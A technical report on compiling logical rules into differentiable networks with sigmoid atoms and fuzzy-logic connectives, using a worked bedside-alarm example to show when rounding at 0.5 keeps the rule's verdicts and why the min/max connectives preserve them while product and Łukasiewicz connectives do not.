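# Turning logical rules into differentiable networks, and how well a 0.5 threshold keeps the rule

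## What it means for a network to stand in for a rule

A Boolean rule is a formula that is either true or false in every situation it applies to. It is built from atoms, which are statements such as "temperature above 38", using the connectives AND, OR and NOT. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, describe an atom as the smallest unit that can receive a truth value. Once every atom has one, the connectives determine the truth of the whole formula, starting from the innermost parts. An AND is true when both its parts are true, an OR is true when at least one is, and a NOT reverses the truth value of whatever it applies to.

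Neural networks compute with real numbers, so to put a rule inside one, a designer replaces true and false with soft truth values, numbers between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and replaces every atom and connective with a continuous function. The result, called a compiled network, takes the same measurements as the rule and returns a number. A user converts that number to a verdict with the half threshold, which treats values above 0.5 as true and values below 0.5 as false. This construction does not guarantee that the verdict matches the rule.

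This report uses a bedside alarm as its example throughout. The alarm should sound if (temperature above 38 °C AND pulse above 100 beats per minute) OR oxygen saturation below 92 per cent. The cut-offs are illustrative and have no clinical standing. The rule's three atoms allow eight combinations of true and false, five of which sound the alarm.

### Why anyone softens a rule

There is no reason to soften the alarm rule unless a network has to learn it. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. A loss function scores the network's errors, and each adjustable number moves a small step down the slope of the loss with respect to that number. A hard comparison has no useful slope. Suppose the cut-off of 38 is adjustable and a patient's temperature is 38.1. Moving the cut-off to 38.05 leaves the atom true and the loss unchanged, so the slope there is zero. When the cut-off reaches 38.1,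 the atom flips, the loss may jump, and the slope does not exist at that point. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the same problem for neurons built on a step function, where the loss either stays constant or jumps as the parameters vary, so gradient descent fails.

The zero slope also blocks training in any network that feeds the rule. Suppose a second neural network estimates the pulse from video of the patient's face. Training it on the alarm's mistakes requires passing the error back through the rule. By the chain rule of calculus, the slope for every weight in the video network contains the slope of the pulse atom as a factor. That factor is zero almost everywhere, so the video network learns nothing from a false alarm. In *Logic of Hypotheses*, Bizzaro and Daniele (2025) compile formulas into differentiable form partly so that a formula can take a perception network's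 outputs as its inputs and the two can learn together.

The usual cure is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that replaces the step:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid σ(z) rises from near 0 to near 1, equals exactly 0.5 at z = 0, and reaches 0.993 at z = 5. The soft version of "x above c" is σ(B(x − c)), and that of "x below c" is σ(B(c − x)), where the steepness B sets how quickly the atom moves from false to true. If a is the soft value of "x above c", its slope with respect to the cut-off is −B·a·(1 − a), which is never zero. For the patient at 38.1 degrees, with a cut-off of 38 and a steepness of 5 per degree, the soft atom is 0.622 and the slope is about −1.18. Raising the cut-off by 0.01 degrees lowers the atom by about 0.012, a small change that gradient descent can use.

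In *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026) present two libraries of soft replacements for hard operations. Each replacement must have useful slopes and must approach the original operation as a softness parameter shrinks to zero. The same parameter governs both properties, so a replacement that follows the hard function more closely has less informative slopes. For a sigmoid, the softness is 1/B, so choosing the steepness B means trading closeness to the hard function against informative slopes.

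### Two patients near the line

The alarm uses a steepness of 5 per degree, 0.2 per beat and 1 per point of oxygen saturation. The values differ because a one-degree rise in temperature is a large change, while a one-beat change in heart rate is trivial. Two example patients illustrate the values the atoms take.

| Atom | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature above 38 | 38.1: soft value 0.622, true | 37.9: soft value 0.378, false |
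| Pulse above 100 | 104: soft value 0.690, true | 120: soft value 0.982, true |
| Oxygen below 92 | 95: soft value 0.047, false | 92.4: soft value 0.401, false |
| Boolean rule | alarm | no alarm |

Patient A narrowly meets both conditions of the first branch. Patient B has a racing pulse but narrowly misses the fever and oxygen cut-offs, so neither branch holds. The Boolean rule discards the size of these margins, but the soft atoms preserve it, giving Patient B's missed conditions values of 0.378 and 0.401, just below the 0.5 threshold for true. The compiled network's output for either patient depends on which functions replace AND and OR, and there are three standard families of these functions.

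### Fidelity

There are two routes from soft atoms to a verdict. One rounds each atom to true or false and then applies the Boolean rule. The other feeds the soft atoms through the soft formula and rounds only the final output. Write ρ for rounding at the half threshold, R for the Boolean rule, F for the soft formula and a₁, …, aₙ for the soft atoms. The compiled network has fidelity at an input when both routes arrive at the same answer:

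ρ(F(a₁, …, aₙ)) = R(ρ(a₁), …, ρ(aₙ))

The network has complete fidelity when this holds at every input. Bizzaro and Daniele state the condition as a theorem about one family of connectives, the minimum and maximum. They take the theorem from Daniele and van Krieken (2025), who proved it in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*.

A sigmoid centred on the cut-off crosses 0.5 at that point, whatever its steepness. Rounding a soft atom therefore gives the hard atom, so the first route applies the original rule to the original measurements. For the alarm, the network is faithful only if its output is above 0.5 for patient A and below 0.5 for patient B.

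A much weaker property, easily mistaken for this one, requires F and R to agree only when every atom is exactly 0 or exactly 1. It can be called "corner agreement" because the soft values of the alarm's three atoms fill a cube, and the purely Boolean cases are its eight corners. Corner agreement doesn't guarantee that F and R will agree after rounding at other points in the cube. For example, multiplication as a soft AND matches the truth table at the corners, since 1 × 1 = 1 and every other product is 0. But if two atoms have values of 0.6 and 0.7, both round to true, so the Boolean AND is true, while their product is 0.42, which rounds to false.

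*CLN2INV* (Ryan, Wong and colleagues, 2019) lists the conditions that a soft AND must meet, including that combining x with 1 gives x and combining x with 0 gives 0. Those two conditions determine the output at all four corners, so every admissible AND passes a corner test, and the test cannot distinguish a good choice from a bad one. A sigmoid also never quite reaches 0 or 1. Barring rounding error, no patient with finite measurements ever sits at a corner, so a check of the truth table examines inputs that the compiled alarm will not receive.

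An output of exactly 0.5 cannot be consistently read as either true or false. The soft NOT of a is 1 − a, so the NOT of 0.5 is also 0.5. If we read 0.5 as false, we must also read its negation as false, although the negation of a false statement should be true. Reading 0.5 as true causes the same problem, since its negation would also be true. Daniele and van Krieken use a different scale, where positive numbers are true, negative numbers are false and NOT flips the sign, and they have to exclude zero for the same reason.

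Bizzaro and Daniele regard the exclusion as mostly a technicality, because a continuous quantity has probability zero of landing on one exact value. That is reasonable for learned weights but less so for instrument readings. A thermometer that reports tenths of a degree will show 38.0 fairly often, and a pulse counter will show 100. For such temperature readings, a designer can move the cut-off to 38.05, which keeps the atom from equaling 0.5 without changing any result of the Boolean rule, though it slightly changes the soft values everywhere else.

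### A general definition of encoding

Fidelity as defined here concerns one formula and one way of reading numbers as truth values. Odense and d'Avila Garcez ask more broadly when a neural network encodes a body of logical knowledge, even if the network looks nothing like a formula. They start from a knowledge base, a set of sentences taken to be true. An interpretation assigns truth values to the atoms, and a model of the knowledge base is an interpretation that makes all its sentences true.

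Their definition relies on an encoding function, which maps states of the network (the values of its neurons) to sets of interpretations. The definition uses only the states that the network converges towards when it runs for long enough or, for a feedforward network, its input-output pairs. An aggregation function, in practice a union or an intersection, merges the interpretations belonging to those states into one set. If that set is non-empty and contains only models of the knowledge base, the network is a neural model of the knowledge base. If the set also suffices to decide what does and does not follow from the knowledge base, the network is a semantic encoding.

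The same work gives an example with two neurons, each of which is on or off and stands for one atom, A or B. Each neuron has a bias of 2, a connection of −1 to itself and a connection of −1.5 to the other, and switches on when its total input is at least zero. If both are off, each receives 2 and switches on. If both are on, each receives 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and switches off. If only one is on, both are on at the next step. The network therefore ends up alternating between "both on" and "both off". Those two states are exactly the models of the sentence "A and B are both true or both false", so the network encodes that sentence even though it never settles into a single state.

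Whether a network stands in for a rule depends almost entirely on how its states are translated into logic. Without restrictions on the translation, any network with a single resting state could count as representing any knowledge base, because one could declare that this state stands for all the knowledge base's models. D'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, compare this to the philosopher John Searle's remark that, if the mapping is free enough, the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. The most common restriction assigns each atom to a single neuron and uses one fixed function, such as the 0.5 threshold, to convert that neuron's value to a truth value.

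The alarm fits this framework if the knowledge base is the single sentence "the alarm sounds if and only if (fever AND fast pulse) OR low oxygen", and each of its four atoms is tied to one number in the compiled network and counts as true when that number is above 0.5. Leaving aside values of exactly 0.5, the network is a neural model of that sentence exactly when its rounded output matches the rule for every input, which is the same condition as fidelity. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) describes the framework's main emphasis as the conditions for this kind of semantic equivalence between whole classes of networks and logical systems.

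Fidelity here is a yes or no for each input. Odense and d'Avila Garcez instead use "fidelity measure" for a score between 0 and 1 that equals 1 only when the network is a neural model. A score of 0.98 means the network is close overall but doesn't identify which patients get the wrong verdict.

### Three places where fidelity can be lost

The thresholded network can first depart from the rule at compilation, before any learning. The atoms round correctly, but the soft connectives combine them into a number on the wrong side of 0.5, as when 0.6 × 0.7 gives 0.42. Proofs that a compiled network is sound do not necessarily rule this out. Ryan and colleagues compile formulas to learn loop invariants, statements that stay true however often a program repeats a loop. Their soundness theorem says that as the sigmoids become infinitely steep, the network's output tends to 1 where the formula is true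 and to 0 where it is false. So for any one patient, some steepness puts the output on the correct side of 0.5. But patients can lie arbitrarily close to a cut-off, so the theorem doesn't provide a single steepness that works for all of them, and it doesn't guarantee that a 0.5 threshold gives the right answer at the steepness a designer actually uses.

Training can make a network stop following the rule it was compiled from. D'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that knowledge written into a network's weights may disappear during training on data, and that no mathematical guarantee prevents this. In the alarm example, training might shift the temperature cut-off from 38 to 38.4. Patient A's temperature atom would then fall from 0.622 to 0.182, and the rule with the new cut-off would give no alarm. Whether this is a fault depends on the network's purpose, so any claim of fidelity after training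 must name the rule used for comparison. The network may now be faithful to a better rule, if the designer wanted data to correct the original, but if the cut-off came from a clinical protocol, the network no longer follows that protocol.

Hardening replaces the trained soft network with a purely Boolean rule, which can reduce fidelity again. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) study networks in which each neuron holds a weighted mixture of the 16 possible two-input logic gates during training and keeps only the gate with the largest weight afterwards. They report that hardening can lower accuracy by 3% on the same data.

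However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of fidelity. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) divides the shortfall of a hardened network into a relaxation gap (the best soft network against the best hard one), a training gap (the trained soft network against the best soft one) and a discretization gap (the hardened network against the soft one it came from). All three are differences in average loss on a task, and the discretization gap can be negative when hardening improves performance. Two networks can have the same average and still disagree on individual cases. If hardening a patient alarm makes it miss one sick patient it used to catch and catch another it used to miss, its accuracy stays the same, but it disagrees with the soft network on both patients.

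## Choosing the AND, OR and NOT

The alarm's soft atoms are built to round correctly, so at compilation only the connectives can put a patient on the wrong side of 0.5. Most designers take their connectives from fuzzy logic, a family of logics in which truth comes in degrees. Its version of AND is the t-norm (short for "triangular norm"). *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) defines a t-norm as a function T of two soft truth values that meets four conditions. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, so T(x, y) = T(y, x). Their grouping doesn't matter either, so T(x, T(y, z)) = T(T(x, y), z). Raising an input never lowers the output. Combining a value with full truth leaves it unchanged, so T(1, x) = x.

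By De Morgan's law, "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)". With 1 − x as NOT, the OR is therefore S(x, y) = 1 − T(1 − x, 1 − y), the t-conorm corresponding to T. If T is multiplication, S is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) = x + y − xy. Three pairs of T and S are the most widely used, and they give different results for the two example patients.

| Family | AND | OR | Patient A (rule: alarm) | Patient B (rule: no alarm) |
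|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 0.622, right | 0.401, right |
| Product | xy | x + y − xy | 0.457, wrong | 0.623, wrong |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(1, x + y) | 0.360, wrong | 0.761, wrong |

Patient A has a temperature atom of 0.622 and a pulse atom of 0.690. Their product is 0.429, and the OR with the oxygen atom of 0.047 raises this only to 0.457. For patient B, the product AND gives 0.371, which is correctly below 0.5, but the OR with the oxygen atom of 0.401 raises it to 0.623. The product network therefore raises no alarm for patient A, who meets the rule, but raises one for patient B, who does not. The Łukasiewicz network gets both patients wrong by wider margins.

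### Why the minimum and maximum survive rounding

The Gödel network succeeds with these patients because rounding the inputs before applying a connective gives the same result as rounding the output afterwards, provided no soft value is exactly 0.5. For AND, if x and y are both above 0.5, their minimum is too, and the Boolean AND is true. If at least one is below 0.5, so is the minimum, and the Boolean AND is false. The argument for OR, which takes the maximum, is symmetric. For NOT, 1 − x is below 0.5 exactly when x is above it.

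The argument above covers one connective at a time, but it extends to whole formulas. The minimum and maximum each return one of their inputs, and 1 − x equals 0.5 only when x does. So if no atom is exactly 0.5, no intermediate result is either, and the same argument applies to each connective in turn, from the innermost outward. It therefore holds for every formula built from the three operations, regardless of nesting depth or the number of inputs to each AND or OR.

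Daniele and van Krieken prove this on their scale of positive and negative numbers. The sigmoid connects that scale to soft truth values because it is increasing and σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). In the alarm, each number on the scale is a margin multiplied by the steepness. Patient A's numbers are 0.5, 0.8 and −3. The smaller of the first two is 0.5, the larger of 0.5 and −3 is 0.5, and σ(0.5) is 0.622. Patient B's numbers are −0.5, 4 and −0.4. The same steps give −0.4, and σ(−0.4) is 0.401.

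The output of a Gödel network is therefore always the value of a single atom or its negation. Patient B's 0.401 is the value of the oxygen atom, which is 0.4 points short of its cut-off. This makes the verdict easy to explain, but small changes in the other atoms have no effect on the output, which makes training harder.

The proof depends on the choice of NOT, and the name "Gödel" can mislead because Gödel logic, in mathematical logic, usually has a different negation, which returns 1 for an input of 0 and 0 for everything else. Under that negation, an atom at 0.3 and its negation, 0, both round to false. Rules of the form "if A then C" can fail in a similar way. Van Krieken and colleagues list an implication, derived from the minimum, that returns 1 when a ≤ c and c otherwise. With a = 0.4 and c = 0.3 it returns 0.3, which rounds to false, even though A also rounds to false and a false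 statement implies anything in Boolean logic. Bizzaro and Daniele suggest rewriting the implication as "not A, or C", so that the theorem applies. The same values then give max(0.6, 0.3) = 0.6, which rounds to true.

### Which way the other families err

The four conditions on a t-norm determine which kind of error it can make at a 0.5 threshold. Raising an input never lowers the output, so T(x, y) is at most T(x, 1), which is x, and likewise at most y. Every t-norm therefore lies at or below the minimum, and every t-conorm lies at or above the maximum. If a soft AND is above 0.5, both inputs must be too, so its only possible error is to give 0.5 or less when both inputs are above 0.5. A soft OR can err only in the other direction, by exceeding 0.5 when neither input does.

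*A generalisation of operators on intuitionistic fuzzy sets using triangular norms* also gives the opposite bounds. The smallest t-norm, which van Krieken and colleagues list as the drastic product, returns the minimum if one input is exactly 1 and returns 0 otherwise. It passes the corner test, but no soft atom in the alarm reaches 1, so this AND would return 0 for every patient, and the first branch could not trigger the alarm however high the fever.

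The product and Łukasiewicz families fall between these extremes. When two atoms are both true, with soft values spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the product falls below 0.5 in about 39 per cent of cases (exactly 2 ln 2 − 1). The Łukasiewicz AND exceeds 0.5 only when the two values add up to more than 1.5, so it wrongly rounds to false in half of cases. If both inputs are equal, they must exceed 0.707 for the product and 0.75 for Łukasiewicz before the AND rounds to true. By De Morgan's law, the ORs wrongly round to true at the same rates when both inputs are false. With two equal false inputs, this happens once they exceed 0.293 for the product family and 0.25 for Łukasiewicz.

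The problem gets worse with more inputs. If a rule requires ten conditions and each has a soft value of 0.9, the product is 0.349 and the Łukasiewicz AND is exactly 0. However, the values of real atoms are not spread evenly, and these cases will be rare in a system whose atoms are nearly always close to 0 or 1.

A formula that mixes connectives can produce both false negatives and false positives. The alarm rule has an AND inside an OR, so the AND causes a missed alarm for patient A and the OR causes a false alarm for patient B. NOT turns one kind of mistake into the other. If x and y are both 0.6, the product AND gives "not (x and y)" a value of 0.64, which rounds to true, although the Boolean formula is false. Mistakes can also cancel. A patient with a temperature atom of 0.65, a pulse atom of 0.7 and an oxygen atom of 0.2 should set off the alarm. The product AND wrongly drops to 0.455,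 but the OR with 0.2 raises the value to 0.564, so the alarm goes off only because a normal oxygen reading increased the value. A test set with many such patients would make the network look more faithful to the rule than it is.

Keeping the product and lowering the threshold fails even for a single AND. Inputs of 0.6 and 0.6 should give true and have a product of 0.36, while inputs of 0.99 and 0.4 should give false but have a product of 0.396. Any threshold low enough to accept 0.36 also accepts 0.396. The alarm has the same problem, since both the product and the Łukasiewicz network score patient B higher than patient A.

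If atoms round at 0.5, no t-norm can use a different cut-off for its output. When one atom is fully true and the other is just below 0.5, the output is just below 0.5 and must count as false, so the cut-off can't be lower. When both atoms are just above 0.5, the output is at most the smaller of the two and must count as true, so the cut-off can't be higher.

### How special the minimum is

The minimum is the only t-norm that commutes with rounding at every threshold, not just at 0.5. Suppose a t-norm T has this property, and let m be the smaller of x and y. For any threshold below m, both inputs count as true, so T(x, y) must lie above that threshold. The threshold can be as close to m as we like, so T(x, y) must be at least m. Every t-norm is at most the minimum, so T(x, y) = m.

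A designer who only ever reads the output at 0.5 needs less than this. One AND that preserves 0.5 alone is

T(x, y) = 0.5 + 2(x − 0.5)(y − 0.5) if both inputs exceed 0.5, and min(x, y) otherwise.

This function is an ordinal sum. It uses multiplication rescaled to the range from 0.5 to 1 when both inputs exceed 0.5, and the minimum otherwise. It meets the four conditions. Setting x = 1 returns y, swapping the inputs changes nothing, and the output never falls as an input rises. Grouping doesn't matter because the function is ordinary multiplication after rescaling when all inputs exceed 0.5, and otherwise the result is the smallest input. When both inputs exceed 0.5, the added term is positive, so the output also exceeds 0.5.

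The matching OR is 0.5 − 2(0.5 − x)(0.5 − y) when both inputs are below 0.5, and the maximum otherwise. With these operators, patient A scores 0.547 and patient B scores 0.476, both on the correct side of 0.5. These scores are closer to 0.5 than the Gödel scores, but patient A's score now depends on pulse as well as temperature.

Gluing at 0.5 is the only way to build a continuous t-norm T whose output exceeds 0.5 whenever both inputs do. Letting both inputs fall towards 0.5 shows that T(0.5, 0.5) is at least 0.5, and it can't be more because a t-norm never exceeds the minimum of its inputs. So T(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. Take any x below 0.5. As z runs from 0 to 1, T(0.5, z) runs continuously from 0 to 0.5, so it equals x for some z. Regrouping gives T(0.5, x) = T(T(0.5, 0.5), z) = T(0.5, z) = x. Raising the 0.5 to any larger y can't lower the result, and the minimum caps it at x, so T(x, y) = x.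 T must therefore equal the minimum whenever one input is below 0.5 and the other is above it. A designer can choose T's values only where both inputs are on the same side of 0.5.

The AND glued into the upper half, from 0.5 to 1, must still return more than 0.5 whenever both inputs are above 0.5. An AND does this after rescaling if, on its original scale from 0 to 1, it never returns 0 for two positive inputs. Ryan and colleagues require the same property for a different purpose, their soundness theorem. The minimum and the product have it, but the Łukasiewicz AND doesn't. If we rescale the Łukasiewicz AND to the upper half, inputs of 0.6 and 0.6 return exactly 0.5, which counts as neither true nor false.

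If T need not be continuous, another option is the nilpotent minimum, listed by van Krieken and colleagues. It returns 0 when x + y is at most 1 and the ordinary minimum otherwise. Two inputs above 0.5 always add up to more than 1, so the 0.5 threshold still works, and both patients get the same scores as under Gödel. But the output jumps as x + y passes 1. Inputs of 0.45 and 0.55 give 0, while 0.45 and 0.56 give 0.45, and the gradients on either side don't reflect this jump.

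Other families approach the minimum without reaching it. The Yager AND, also in their list, is 1 − ((1 − x)^p + (1 − y)^p)^(1/p), cut off at 0. At p = 1 it is the Łukasiewicz AND, and as p grows it tends to the minimum. With p = 2, patient A scores 0.514 and patient B 0.551, so only A's verdict is right. With p = 4 they score 0.585 and 0.464, and both verdicts are right. But even then, two equal inputs must exceed 0.58 before their AND rounds to true. Any finite p leaves a band of wrong verdicts near 0.5, so testing on a few patients can't distinguish a faithful network from one with a narrow band.

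### Rules that mention an atom twice

In Boolean logic, "A or A" is just A. If A is 0.4, the product OR gives 0.64 and the Łukasiewicz OR gives 0.8, so with a 0.5 threshold, repeating a false statement makes it true. The maximum gives 0.4. Van Krieken and colleagues call a connective idempotent if it returns x when both inputs are x, and the minimum is the only idempotent t-norm in their table.

Rules can become redundant when people merge them. Suppose one protocol sounds an alarm for low oxygen, another sounds it for low oxygen with a fast pulse, and a designer joins the two with OR. The second condition is a special case of the first, so the merged rule is equivalent to "low oxygen". Patient B's oxygen atom is 0.401, which is below 0.5, so there should be no alarm. But the product network computes 0.401 × 0.982 = 0.394 for the second condition, then combines 0.401 and 0.394 into 0.637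 and sounds the alarm. A product network's output thus depends on how the rule is written, even when the logic is the same. Simplifying a rule before compiling it removes such redundancy but doesn't fix the underlying errors, since the original alarm mentions each atom only once and still fails for both patients.

The comparison looks different for "A or not A", a tautology, which is a formula that is true whether its atoms are true or false. At A = 0.4, its value is 0.6 under Gödel, 0.76 under product and 1 under Łukasiewicz. Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, score each family by the average value it gives a tautology as the atoms range evenly from 0 to 1. For "A or not A", Gödel scores 0.75, product 0.83 and Łukasiewicz 1. Across all the tautologies they test, they find that Łukasiewicz preserves truth best.

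This ranking nearly reverses the one for fidelity, because the score depends on how close a value is to 1, while the half threshold only requires a value above 0.5. All three families pass this weaker test on "A or not A", but the product and Łukasiewicz families fail it on other tautologies. The product family fails when "A or not A", "B or not B" and "C or not C" are joined with AND. With each atom at 0.45, each part has a value of 0.7525 and the whole formula has a value of 0.426, which rounds to false. The Łukasiewicz family fails on "if A or A or A, then A". With A at 0.3, the condition has a value of 0.9, and "not that, or A" comes to 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Under Gödel connectives no tautology can round to false, because the rounding theorem would then give a Boolean counterexample.

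The "if and only if" in a formula can also lower the score for Gödel connectives, even when repetition causes no error. Medina Grespan and colleagues give "A if and only if A and A" a Gödel score of 0.75, although min(a, a) is exactly a. "A if and only if A" also scores 0.75 in the Gödel family, so the shortfall doesn't come from repeating A in the "and".

### Elkan's theorem and the limits of fuzzy logic

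A well-known argument by the computer scientist Charles Elkan holds that min, max and 1 − x collapse into ordinary two-valued logic, which may make the rounding result seem doubtful. *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, 1994) presents the argument with replies from other researchers and Elkan's answer to them. Elkan adds a fourth postulate to the three connectives, which is that logically equivalent sentences must have equal truth values. He then takes two ways of writing "if A then B", namely "not (A and not B)" and "B, or (not A and not B)".

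If A and B have soft values a and b, the first sentence has the value max(1 − a, b) and the second has the value max(b, min(1 − a, 1 − b)). Whenever a < b < 1 − a, the first equals 1 − a and the second is smaller, so requiring them to be equal rules out all such pairs. On the square of pairs (a, b), these form a triangle whose base is one edge of the square and whose tip is the centre. Swapping A and B, replacing A with "not A", or doing both rules out the triangles on the other three edges. Only the diagonals remain, so b must equal either a or 1 − a. If that holds for every pair of sentences, the system has at most two truth values.

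This difference doesn't change the verdict for patient B. Let A be "temperature above 38", with value 0.378, and B be "oxygen below 92", with value 0.401. The two sentences then have values 0.622 and 0.599, which differ, as Elkan's argument predicts. But both are above 0.5, and the Boolean sentence is true. By the rounding theorem, any two classically equivalent sentences fall on the same side of 0.5. If Elkan's postulate required equal verdicts instead of equal numbers, Gödel connectives would satisfy it with a continuum of truth values.

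Most of the replies attacked the postulate. Dubois, Prade and Smets write that no serious author on fuzzy sets had ever adopted it. They point out that min, max and 1 − x keep many Boolean laws, including distributivity, but lose two. "A and not A" can be as high as 0.5 instead of always being 0, and "A or not A" can be as low as 0.5 instead of always being 1. They present this as natural for gradual properties such as "tall". These bounds are also enough for the 0.5 threshold, since they prevent a contradiction from rounding to true.

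Klir and Yuan object that the proof uses eight equivalences although the theorem names only one. For a fixed pair of sentences, that one equivalence implies only that a + b ≥ 1 or b ≤ a. Elkan answers that the named equivalence is a schema, in which A and B may stand for any sentences, including negated ones. The theorem is correct on that reading, but whether the postulate is desirable remains in dispute.

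Elkan concedes that the collapse disappears if we allow only the equivalences that hold under min, max and 1 − x, but maintains that these permit only restricted reasoning and that long chains of inference can reach inconsistent conclusions. Dubois, Prade and Smets respond with R. C. T. Lee's 1972 result on resolution, the inference step that takes "A or B" and "not A, or C" and concludes "B or C". If both premises have values above 0.5, the conclusion's value lies between theirs. For verdicts, the rounding theorem covers every classical inference, however long the chain. If the premises have values above 0.5, rounding every atom makes them true in the Boolean sense. Everything that classically follows from them is then true too, so its soft value must also exceed 0.5.

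De Silva and Attikiouzel object to the numbers themselves. They imagine a passenger on a crashed plane about whom nothing is known. If "alive" gets 0.5, so do "dead" and "both dead and alive", though any sane person would give a value of 0 to the last of these. This is a fair criticism of the number, and it also applies to 0.4, which would give "both dead and alive" a value of 0.4. But 0.4 correctly rounds to false, and 0.5 is the one value that the theorem excludes. The rounding result justifies the verdict but gives no reason to treat 0.4 as a degree of belief. Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, similarly rejects Elkan's paradox but holds that its failure doesn't by itself justify using fuzzy logic to model vagueness or uncertainty.

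Trillas and Alsina (2001), in *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered*, show that Elkan's equivalence can be kept as an exact equation, but basically only by giving up De Morgan's laws. There is no reason to give them up in a network that only has to deliver verdicts.

Oscar Garcia, an electrical engineer, anticipates the rounding theorem in one of the replies. He describes expert systems that sort soft values into three groups, for example false below 0.4, true above 0.6 and neutral in between. With the minimum as AND, the groups of the inputs determine the group of the result, so true and neutral make neutral, and false with anything makes false. This works because the minimum commutes with rounding at 0.4 and at 0.6, while 1 − x swaps the two thresholds. For the alarm, patient A would count as true and patient B, at 0.401, as neutral, which might prompt a nurse to take the readings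 again. The ordinal sum built above can't support such a neutral band, because it combines two true values of 0.7 into 0.58, which is neutral.

More broadly, no fuzzy logic satisfies every law of classical logic. Daniele and van Krieken cite Gupta and Qi's *Theory of T-norms and fuzzy inference methods* (1991) for this. Greenhoe's *Boolean and ortho fuzzy subset logics* (2014) traces the conflict to two older results. Bellman and Giertz showed in 1973 that distributivity implies idempotence, and that only min and max are idempotent. Dubois and Prade showed in 1980 that a logic with "A or not A" always equal to 1 can't be idempotent.

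For t-norms and their matching t-conorms, the clash has a short proof. Distributivity makes "x and (1 or 1)" equal to "(x and 1) or (x and 1)". The left side is x and the right side is "x or x", so the OR is idempotent. An idempotent OR can't exceed the larger of its inputs, because raising the smaller input to match the larger gives exactly the larger, so the OR must be the maximum. Then "x or not x" is max(x, 1 − x), which equals 1 only when x is 0 or 1.

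Greenhoe gets around the older results by dropping their implicit assumption that a connective's output depends only on the two numbers it receives. The connectives of a compiled alarm satisfy this assumption, but an exact probability calculation does not, because it also depends on whether the two inputs share an atom.

None of this contradicts the rounding theorem, because rounding can map a system that lacks a law to one that has it. Reducing whole numbers to odd or even does the same. The parity of a sum depends only on the parities of the numbers added, so adding first or reducing first gives the same result. The equation x + x = 0 holds only for zero among whole numbers, but its counterpart for parities always holds, because any number added to itself is even. Similarly, at A = 0.4 the soft value of "A or not A" is 0.6, which is not 1 but rounds to 1.

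## Softening comparisons on real numbers, and how steep they must be

The product and Łukasiewicz networks misclassify patients A and B, but both families match the Boolean rule when every atom is exactly 0 or 1. Increasing the steepness moves each atom towards 0 or 1, so both networks must classify both patients correctly once the steepness is high enough. The steepness needed depends on how close the measurements are to their cut-offs and how many atoms the rule contains. Only the Gödel network rounds correctly at any steepness.

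### What happens at the cut-off

The sigmoid gives a tie between t and u a value of 0.5, which reads as neither true nor false, and so does any other S-curve that meets the conditions in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024). Ryan and colleagues, who call their compiled networks Continuous Logic Networks (CLNs), break the tie with a small positive offset ε:

"t above u" becomes σ(B(t − u − ε))

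"t at least u" becomes σ(B(t − u + ε))

The soft "above" now crosses 0.5 at u + ε, and the soft "at least" crosses it at u − ε. "At most" is the negation of "above", so it also crosses at u + ε. "Equals" is the AND of "at least" and "at most", which makes it true in a band of about ε on either side of u. Ryan and colleagues illustrate the curves with B = 20 and ε = 0.2, which gives these values:

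| t − u | t above u | t at least u | t equals u (product AND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.000 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| −0.1 | 0.002 | 0.881, wrong | 0.879, wrong |
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.964 |
| 0.1 | 0.119, wrong | 0.998 | 0.879, wrong |
| 0.3 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.119 |

Ties are now classified correctly, but "t above u" wrongly gets a value below 0.5 when t is above u by less than ε. Raising B does not narrow this range and only pushes the wrong values closer to 0. For example, at B = 100, a t that is 0.1 above u gets a value of 0.00005.

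A designer who shrinks the offset ε may also have to raise the steepness B. With no offset, two equal numbers give "at least" and "at most" the value 0.5 each, and their product is 0.25, so the network would classify 7 = 7 as false. Under the product AND, equal numbers count as equal only if B·ε exceeds 0.88, and under the Łukasiewicz AND only if it exceeds 1.10. If B·ε is already near that limit, halving ε requires at least doubling B.

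Paulus and colleagues use the same shifted curves in their libraries but set ε to machine precision, the smallest relative difference the computer can represent, which makes the strip negligible. For equality, they double the soft value of "the distance between t and u is at most 0", so that equal numbers score about 1 instead of 0.5. With the sigmoid, the result exceeds 0.5 when the numbers differ by less than about 1.63/B, or 0.08 at B = 20. This band does narrow as the steepness rises.

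When measurements come in fixed steps, the offset doesn't misclassify any readings. If a monitor reports the pulse in whole beats, an offset of 0.5 puts the crossing at 100.5, and no reading falls between 100 and 100.5. For a thermometer that shows tenths of a degree, moving the cut-off to 38.05 is the same adjustment, with ε = 0.05.

### Steepness has units

The sigmoid's input must be a pure number, so B's unit is the inverse of the feature's unit. The alarm's steepness of 5 per degree Celsius equals 2.78 per degree Fahrenheit. If a designer converts the readings and the cut-off to Fahrenheit but leaves B at 5, the atom becomes 1.8 times as steep.

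Setting B too low does more harm than setting it too high. Suppose a new monitor reports oxygen saturation as a fraction, 0.98 instead of 98 per cent, and the designer changes the cut-off to 0.92 but leaves B at 1 instead of raising it to 100. A patient has a temperature of 37.6, a pulse of 98 and a saturation of 0.98, so none of the three atoms is true. The oxygen atom is σ(−0.06) = 0.485, when it should be 0.002. The temperature and pulse atoms, 0.119 and 0.401, multiply to 0.048, and the product OR raises 0.485 to 0.510. This is above the 0.5 threshold, so the alarm sounds when it shouldn't. With B = 100 the output is 0.050.

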